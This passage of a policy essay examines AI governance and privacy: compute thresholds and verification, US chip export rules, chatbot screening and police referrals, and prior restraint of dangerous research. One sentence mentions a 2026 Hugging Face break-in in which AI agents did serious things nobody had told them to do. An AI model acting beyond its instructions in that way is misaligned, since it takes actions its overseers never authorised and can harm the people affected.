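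Inspection also conflicts with protecting customers from their cloud provider. Many worry that the provider will steal their work, and newer chips can run a job in a sealed mode that prevents the provider from reading it. A state that wants providers to inspect jobs has to ban this mode or build a way around it, and either would make honest customers less secure.

Between rival states, the obstacle to monitoring is that each wants to protect its secrets. Sastry and colleagues think that monitoring workloads with current techniques would probably be too intrusive for an international agreement, and that even inspectors who came only to count chips might learn other secrets.

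### Proving a claim without showing the work

A regulator usually needs to know something narrow, such as whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues suggest that new technology could reveal only that, perhaps as a single bit of information. Arms-control researchers have developed similar "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm a fact about a nuclear warhead without learning how it works.

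One approach relies on a chip that, in sealed mode, can sign a statement about which software it is running. That software could count operations and stop at the limit. The customer's data stays hidden, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of the signing keys. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal such keys from its main processor with equipment costing less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness because a data centre's owner always has physical access and may be the one the regulator is checking.

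Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it performed a computation as claimed and lets anyone check the proof without seeing the data. Nobody has to trust the chip, but producing the proof takes a great deal of extra computing. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps.

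In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a compromise. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector reruns a random sample of the stretches between them to check that each one produces the next snapshot. If the developer has faked 5% of the stretches, an inspector who reruns 60 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But rerunning a stretch requires its training data, so the method exposes part of the developer's work unless the rerun happens on a sealed machine that both sides trust.

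These methods cover only the chips that the regulator knows about. A developer could prove that one data centre obeyed the limit while breaking it in another, so the proofs are useful only alongside a registry or inspections. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave low grades to monitoring through special hardware or software, but high grades to tracking shipments and inspecting data centres. On their assessment, states could already count chips, but could not yet reliably verify what the chips were computing without looking inside.

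Even a yes-or-no answer can be intrusive. A government could demand proof that a model's training data contained no banned books, and a developer's refusal would imply that the data contained some. Designs that reveal only such answers largely address the complaint that people lose control of their information. They address the republican complaint about arbitrary power only if the law limits which questions officials may ask.

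### Five safeguards from 2024

Besides threats to privacy and commercial secrets, Sastry and colleagues warn that thieves would want a central record of who has compute, that attackers could hijack a switch that turns chips off remotely, and that officials could use control over compute to suppress dissent or favour particular companies.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five safeguards. Governments should exempt small-scale computing and ordinary chips from controls, and use technology that preserves privacy. They should reserve controls on compute for harms so large that penalties or compensation afterwards would be inadequate. They should review the thresholds for these controls at least once a year. The law should also limit what information regulators can ask for, and provide for public consultation, judicial review, whistleblower protection and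 public reports.

The United States has followed this advice only in part. The main new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers advanced chips in data centres, not home computers. It depends on who the customer is and how much compute they get, so nobody has to read any code. But the government issued it as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual public consultation beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

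### A rule about China

The new rule closes a gap in American export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had held since 2009 that its rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

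An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 this is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so renting 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

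This is in effect a know-your-customer rule. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, much as the 2024 proposal would have required, though for a different purpose. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule's text, which Johnson quotes, refers to undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models.

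Johnson connects the rule with growing concern about hacking and biological weapons. A control on chips could reduce those dangers too, but this rule is a poor fit for preventing catastrophe. The exporter needs a licence if a Chinese-owned company wants to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia to forecast floods, while an American company can train the world's most capable model on 100,000 chips in the United States without one.

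Other recent measures depend on nationality too. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, cloud providers were to treat certain foreign requests for help with training as a warning sign, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, but the November rule repealed most of it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to China. The conditions include checks against unauthorised remote use. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies need licences wherever they are.

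A safety rule that covered only foreign customers would raise the same doubt about whether it was necessary as Britain's detention of only foreign terrorism suspects did. Singling out China makes more sense if the aim is to deny a rival state a military advantage. But then the government has to justify the burden on the flood forecasters by the need to deny that advantage, rather than by the risk of a catastrophe that might kill eight billion people.

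### Halting AI development

Barnett and colleagues consider much more demanding controls. In one plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They then either shut down the world's AI chips or allow only verified work on them, ban research into more efficient algorithms, and restrict the release of models. The plan might also require limits on running existing models, which would affect far more people than limits on training.

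Another plan from Barnett and colleagues is to stop making new AI chips. Inspectors would need to watch only a few dozen advanced factories, and rival states could easily confirm that these had closed. This would protect privacy unusually well, since nobody would need to know what anyone was computing. But it would also take away the freedom to buy new AI chips, even from hospitals and universities. Barnett and colleagues think the plan might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. That looks optimistic if better algorithms keep making existing chips more useful.

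In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number Sastry and colleagues estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations and accept monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

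At 30% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to perform 10²² operations and nearly seven years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a cluster just under the limit couldn't break the training ban in any reasonable time. But at roughly $30,000 a chip, 16 H100s cost less than $500,000, and many university departments and start-ups have larger clusters. Few of them pose any danger, so the treaty's drafters would have to argue that monitoring is a modest contribution to everyone's safety. That argument is plausible for counting chips annually, but much less so for continuously monitoring a department's experiments.

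### When the threshold reaches the home

Any fixed threshold becomes less protective as algorithms improve. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every 8.4 months. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, assuming chips and prices stay as they were in 2024.

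| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Cost of renting them | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | $520 million | The largest companies |
| 5 | 7 × 10²³ | 310 | $3.7 million | A start-up |
| 7 | 10²³ | 42 | $510,000 | A university laboratory |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 | $26,000 | Someone at home |

The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At 13 months, the same model would still need about 70 chips after ten years. Kembery also warns that progress could plateau. But chips are getting cheaper too, and he cites a projection that the total cost of reaching a given capability could fall a thousandfold in five years.

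Sastry and colleagues point out that the most capable models will probably still need huge clusters, so regulators could raise the threshold over time and keep watching only the largest developers. This works if the danger comes from whichever models are the most advanced, but not if it comes from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a virus. Hobbyists would eventually be able to train a model that only the largest companies can train today.

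A government could then lower the threshold until it covered home computers, a policy close to Bostrom's surveillance of everyone. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but not if dangerous AI comes to need very little compute or advanced models have already spread. This is partly why they want to ban research into better algorithms. If that research stopped, the threshold could stay high and the state would have less reason to monitor people's homes, but it would be protecting their privacy by restricting what scientists may study.

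Sastry and colleagues suggest building defences before dangerous capabilities become cheap, with help from the powerful models that large clusters can train. That would spare both the scientists and the hobbyists, provided the defences were ready in time.

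## Monitoring what people ask AI systems to do

Most people use the leading AI models through a company's servers, so the company can examine every request without inspecting anyone's computer. Developers use this access to look for the few users who might be planning serious harm, so software checks everyone else's messages too.

### From a classifier to a police report

Screening starts with classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several during one conversation, each looking for a different kind of harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic checks the user's messages and the model's answers in real time, and blocks a narrow class of dangerous information. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a two-stage system in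 which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous.

A broad classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but interrupts more innocent people. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that it had started with a very broad biology classifier for its Fable 5 model because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release. The earlier release therefore meant more interruptions for users with harmless biology questions.

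OpenAI's staff review what its software flags, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour, then dismiss the case, pass it on for investigation or ban the user. Banned users can appeal. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time.

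Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation, and nobody could then check whether the score was justified.

Published figures give little indication of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If the reversed bans were the only mistakes, fewer than 0.4% of all bans were wrong, but if bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million were, or 11%. Neither figure is an error rate for catastrophic misuse, because the total covers every kind of violation, including using the service from an unsupported country.

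OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

### Checking who is asking

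Companies also want to know who is using some advanced abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using certain models through its API. With GPT-5 it announced a less restricted version for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence, and in February 2026 it introduced a similar scheme for cybersecurity.

These checks resemble Mill's register of poison buyers. A security researcher who gives her name can do work that the ordinary safeguards would block, and the company needs no reason to distrust her before asking for it. But companies monitor verified users as well, so her name ends up on a record of what she asked. That seems reasonable in exchange for help with breaking into computer systems. It would be much less reasonable for help with understanding a sexually transmitted infection, where anonymity matters a great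 deal and there is almost no danger to others.

Vetting can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. An independent biologist may have no institution to confirm her work, or may live in a country whose documents the company doesn't accept. If the company refuses her access, it should at least tell her why and let her appeal, as should happen when someone is refused a licence.

### Whether a company can violate privacy

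Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer search can't invade anyone's privacy, because a computer isn't a sentient being. The argument is stronger for chatbots, since the software has to process a message to answer it. But a user who asks for an answer hasn't asked for a score that the company may keep for years, or for a stranger to read the conversation if the score is high enough. The intrusion is small for most users but serious for those whose conversations other people read.

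Users' agreement to a company's terms is weak evidence that they consent to monitoring, because few people read the terms and the terms change. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy has allowed the company to give conversations to the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026). The policy doesn't cover business accounts. An earlier version let Anthropic use flagged conversations to train its safety models even if the user hadn't agreed to training. Consent would mean more if the sign-up page stated plainly that software scans every conversation, that staff may read some of them, and that the company may call the police.

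Someone who objects to monitoring can run an open model on her own computer, where no company sees what she types. This is a real alternative if she wants to talk about her marriage, but much less so if she needs the most capable model or if her employer has built a commercial model into the software she uses at work.

The case for screening also weakens the argument that users have a choice. Screening prevents a catastrophe only if every provider of a sufficiently dangerous model does it, and then users can't avoid it by switching providers. Its defenders then have to rely on what innocent people owe one another. That may well include tolerating automated scans for weapons plans, but having staff read conversations to see who sounds angry is a much greater imposition.

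Governments can push companies towards this more intrusive monitoring. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting because the killer had used ChatGPT. Two days later O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, promised in a letter that the company would work with the government on OpenAI's criteria for referring users and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. A company that expects lawsuits for failing to report users, and few for reporting them too readily, has good reason to report more people.

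### When a private search becomes a state search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't apply to the employees' search, and that the agents could look at what the employees had already seen.

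That makes human review legally important. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known images of child abuse. A federal appeals court held that the investigator who opened the attachments needed a warrant because no Google employee had looked at them first. By the same reasoning, police would generally need a warrant to read a conversation that only a classifier had examined. Other appeals courts have been more lenient.

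A private search can also count as a state search if the government is sufficiently involved in it. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that authorised railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol. The Court held that the government had encouraged the tests enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, even where the rules didn't require them. It still upheld the tests, even without suspicion of individual crew members, because an impaired crew could cause great loss of life.

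If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for weapons plans, the scanning would almost certainly count as a state search. The government would cite *Skinner*, and users could answer that, unlike the train crews in that case, they had not chosen a dangerous and heavily regulated job. As long as companies scan voluntarily, users can't make this constitutional argument. European users have somewhat more protection, because EU data protection law binds companies directly. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent must show that the user's rights don't override them.

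Stored conversations can also be obtained through ordinary legal demands. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the earlier 75. The numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a conversation that the company had deleted could not be obtained this way.

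### What people stopped reading after 2013

Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 let researchers measure how people behave once they learn about surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views were about 20% lower after the disclosures, and the trend, which had been rising, began to fall. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar drop.

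In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to embarrass the searcher or get them in trouble with the government. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly two points on Google's 100-point index. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

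Together, these studies are good evidence that surveillance can deter lawful reading, but weaker evidence of how much, since public interest in terrorism changes for many reasons and neither dataset follows individuals. They also concern broad state surveillance. A company's scan for instructions on making a virus is much narrower and might deter only people with questions about virology. But people react to what they think a company is looking for, so someone who reads about an arrest over a chatbot conversation may avoid asking about depression because she doesn't know that the scan would not flag her question.

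Such studies also cannot show whether scanning prevents attacks. If a dozen would-be attackers gave up, the drop would be too small to notice among millions of page views.

In 2025 Jabari Kwesi and colleagues published interviews with 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting conversations with a therapist also covered their chats. The sample is small, and the interviews didn't measure changes in behaviour, but they suggest that some people confide in chatbots because they misunderstand the law. Telling them the truth would make their consent more meaningful and might also make them say less. AI companies could test this by comparing how often people raised sensitive subjects before and after a well-publicised police referral. Only the companies have this data, whereas Wikipedia's page views are public.

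### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five children and a teacher at a school, DW reported. OpenAI had flagged the killer's account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, according to the law firm Edelson's campaign page, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary says the company's revised criteria would now lead to a referral. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

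Professionals with much stronger duties of confidentiality sometimes have to break them. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man awaiting sentence in British Columbia had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill sex workers. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose it. The court looked for a clear and imminent danger of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. California's highest court had gone further in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

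If a psychiatrist may break confidentiality in such a case, a chatbot company can hardly promise total secrecy. But a psychiatrist has met the patient, while a reviewer at an AI company sees only text and may not be able to tell whether it is a threat, a short story or a joke.

On OpenAI's account of what it saw, the June 2025 conversations wouldn't have met the *Smith v. Jones* test, and the later killings don't by themselves prove that the decision was unreasonable. But the imminence requirement suits a therapist, who can ask again next week, better than a company, which can no longer monitor a user it has banned. OpenAI learned only after the attack that the killer had used a second account. This is a reason to set a somewhat lower threshold for referral when a company bans a user over violence.

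Lowering the threshold for reporting users can also cause harm. OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI for allegedly discussing plans to kill his son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and Rijo reports his lawyer's complaint that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. According to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported that she had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She had been using the chatbot as a diary, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). She may have been dangerous, but people also write things in diaries because they don't intend to do them.

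A company that refers someone should at least send the whole exchange, because the model's replies may show whether the user was planning, pretending or being led along. Outsiders also need to be able to check the company's referral decisions. OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the killer's chat history and is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

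A plan to release a pandemic virus would justify a referral at a lower probability, because far more people could die. It might also be easier to judge, since reviewers could examine technical questions and purchases as well as expressions of anger. However, a real virologist's questions could look much the same.

### Scams, spies and activists

Companies use the same monitoring for much smaller harms. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had closed accounts that belonged to romance scammers, had ties to Chinese police, or were behind influence campaigns, including one that tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. The monitoring had several purposes from early on, so this isn't a clear case of a tool spreading beyond its first aim. OpenAI was already reporting bans for influence operations in 2024, before it introduced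 its strictest biology safeguards. Citing the risk of a pandemic therefore justifies only part of the monitoring, and its defenders have to justify the rest separately.

Some of the remaining monitoring is easy to defend. Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, describes cases in which Anthropic examined its users' activity and found governments using its model to watch people, which is a worse invasion of privacy than Anthropic's own monitoring. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Preventing distillation protects the company's business as well as any safety interest, so it is a weaker reason for reading private conversations.

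Germany's Federal Constitutional Court lets police reuse data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose only if they could lawfully have collected it for that purpose. By the same standard, a company that scans for weapons plans could act on a murder plot it came across, but it couldn't search the flagged conversations for critics of the company.

In September 2026 the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeated the claim. Anthropic didn't respond to *The American Prospect*, but *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026) reports that the company denies the claims.

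The evidence supports a narrower charge. In a podcast, Anthropic's security staff described using a contractor's alerts about a protest to steer an executive around it. A job advertisement listed "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. The company had also told *The Wall Street Journal* that it follows "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process". It is fair to object to listing lawful protest with terrorism. But nearly all of this evidence concerns physical security, and none of it shows that Anthropic searches conversations with Claude for opposition to AI.

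Anthropic reported a San Francisco man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking. Anthropic wouldn't show the police the messages, citing its policy. It was reasonable to report the threat, as almost any company would. But the people who judged how serious it was work for the man it was aimed at, so an outside reviewer should check whether Anthropic is as quick to report threats against strangers.

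## Research secrecy and prior restraint

AI companies can train their models to refuse questions about dangerous science, but they can't stop a scientist from publishing the answers. A state that wants to stop her has to restrict what she says. If it acts before she publishes, the restriction is a prior restraint, which American courts are much less willing to uphold than punishment afterwards.

### Why courts would rather punish than censor

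William Blackstone generally preferred preventing wrongs to punishing them, but he made an exception for the press. He wrote that freedom of the press meant the absence of "previous restraints", and that anyone who published something unlawful could be tried for it.

There are good reasons for the exception. To punish a publisher, the state must usually convince a jury that a particular publication broke the law, and by then the public has read it and can form its own view. A censor can block publication with just an order, and readers may never learn what they missed. Someone who disobeys an injunction can also generally be jailed for contempt even if the injunction was unconstitutional, whereas a defendant in a criminal trial can argue that the law she is charged under is unconstitutional.

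In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn a state court order closing a scurrilous Minneapolis newspaper that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. Chief Justice Hughes allowed a few exceptions to the rule against prior restraint, and said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Publishing those dates could let a submarine sink a ship within a week, and nobody could undo the harm.

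The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), concerned a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government got a court order that stopped the newspaper from publishing it for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. The majority agreed that the government hadn't justified the restraint but disagreed about what would justify one. Justice Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its ...". Mark and Scher attribute this test to the whole Court, but only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion. The test has still become the usual starting point for analyzing prior restraint.

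The preference for later punishment assumes that society will be able to punish. If a paper taught thousands of people to make a pandemic virus, convicting its author wouldn't undo the spread of that knowledge. This is the best argument for prior restraint, and it closely resembles the argument for licensing developers instead of suing them.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Congress first wrote this kind of secrecy into law for nuclear weapons. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was fairly liberal about research and had a section called "Dissemination of Information". While Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the section became "Control of Information".

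Under the Act and its 1954 successor, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless officials declassify it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". The rule applies to everyone, whereas ordinary classification covers information that the government produces or controls. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone from library books could not lawfully share it.

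The rule came into conflict with the First Amendment in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about nuclear weapons secrecy. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants and interviewed government employees, with the Department of Energy's permission, and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He hoped explaining the bomb would encourage public debate about disarmament. A draft reached a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who sent it to the department.

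The department asked a federal court to block the article. The judge's first order, described in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), barred the magazine's staff from disclosing "in any manner" any restricted data in the article. The Progressive accepted that press freedom has limits but argued that the article would not cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. A physicist at one of the department's laboratories swore that any competent physicist could work out the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb.

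The government said that publication would "substantially increase the risk" of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner, but it didn't claim that disaster was imminent or certain. The judge still found that the test was met. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would be bad, but that wrongly allowing it to publish could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody would have any rights.

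This is close to an expected-value argument that leaves out the probability, so it would justify suppressing anything that might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. In this case the chance was probably small. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so the article was of practical use only to a country that had already built one.

The hearing was also troubling because the most important evidence was secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then couldn't tell their clients what the government had said about them.

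The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and the judge refused to lift the order. Several government scientists wrote a letter pointing out that officials had confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct by fighting the article so hard. The department classified the letter, but a student newspaper printed it. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had deduced. A Wisconsin newspaper published Hansen's letter on September 16, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, and Morland's article appeared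 in November.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says the judge's opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions. It is weak precedent, because no higher court reviewed it and no other judge has to follow it. The case is better evidence of the limits of enforcement, since a court order that silences one magazine does little to stop a hobbyist in another state who has worked out the same thing.

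European law treats prior restraint similarly. *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991) concerned British newspapers that wanted to report the contents of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. The European Court of Human Rights said that prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny" but aren't always unlawful. It accepted Britain's injunctions against the newspapers up to July 1987, when the book went on sale in the United States, but found that they violated freedom of expression after that.

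### Bird flu in ferrets

The most similar dispute in biology never reached an American court. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

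That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The panel could not compel anyone, but the journals delayed publication. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

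In March the panel changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested, and health officials wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry. The compromise had also proved impractical, because nobody had a system for giving the withheld details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

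The Dutch government went beyond persuasion and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so it is still unsettled whether the requirement was lawful.

No one is known to have used either paper to make a weapon, but this is only weak evidence that publication was wise, since an attack was always unlikely in any given year. The dispute does show that a delay of a few months can be useful even when the paper eventually appears in full, because the panel used that time to learn things about the virus that it hadn't known when it first voted.

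### Whether AI research could meet the test

Under the scheme that Mark and Scher examine, government agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done in universities and companies. They expect courts to hold that the First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. (Whether it protects code and model weights is a separate question.)

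Labelling a paper secret doesn't restrain anyone until the government enforces the label. Prosecuting people after they publish is awkward because a trial can force officials to reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher note that leak prosecutions are rare for this reason, and that prosecutions over nuclear data are even rarer. The government would therefore be tempted to block publication in advance. Mark and Scher call this a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume is unconstitutional.

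Mark and Scher support classification in principle, but they doubt that it would survive a legal challenge without hard evidence of danger. The destructive power of nuclear weapons was well known by 1979. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, there had been no comparable demonstration for AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would slightly strengthen the government's case, since AI agents did serious things that nobody had told them to do. But it killed no one, and it wouldn't show that any particular paper was dangerous.

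Extinction is certainly irreparable, but the other parts of Stewart's test are much harder to meet. Suppose that 1,000 papers on more efficient training together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that each contributes equally. Each paper then causes 80,000 deaths in expectation. But it raises the chance of extinction by only one in 100,000, so no judge could find that publishing it would "surely" cause the damage. The harm wouldn't be direct either, because other people would first have to adopt the method, build a dangerous system and fail to control it. It also might not be immediate, since those steps could take years.

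A defender of classification could object that a court that considers one paper at a time will approve all 1,000, just as someone who considers fifty small dangers separately will ignore all of them. Congress avoided this problem with nuclear weapons by making a whole subject secret. That is a fair point about how to judge the risk, but a restriction on a whole subject is harder to defend. Few people outside weapons programmes need to know how a hydrogen bomb works, but methods for training AI more efficiently are useful to hospitals, translators and weather services. A rule that covered all of these methods would classify a good part of computer science.

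Some individual papers might meet the test, such as a short set of instructions that would let anyone with an open model and a rented chip get a reliable protocol for making a pandemic virus. The harm would be fairly direct, it could begin within weeks, and nobody could recall the instructions. A court could block that paper even if the government had not classified the field. So the test probably rules out secrecy for research that makes AI generally more capable, but leaves room to block dangerous instructions like these.

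### Secrets that researchers keep themselves

A scientist who decides not to publish her own results is exercising her freedom of speech, which includes the freedom to say nothing, so she isn't being censored. Companies are also free to keep their methods secret, although employees who must keep quiet may have complaints.

The most successful case of voluntary secrecy also concerned the atomic bomb. Early in 1940 Leo Szilard held back a paper on nuclear chain reactions, and other physicists in the United States began to do the same. According to a history of classification cited by Mark and Scher, the most important of the withheld papers showed that graphite could control the speed of neutrons in a reactor. German scientists also measured graphite, but they got the wrong answer and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. If they had read the American paper, their project might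 have gone quite differently.

Even this secrecy revealed something. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb.

The table shows how long several well-known secrets lasted.

| What someone withheld | Who chose secrecy | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
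| Graphite measurements, 1940 | Physicists, then the US government | About five years | The war ended |
| A method of public-key encryption, 1973 | British intelligence | About four years | American academics invented it independently |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, 1974 | IBM, at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | About 16 years | Israeli academics discovered it independently |
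| Morland's article, 1979 | A US court | About six months | Others published similar information |
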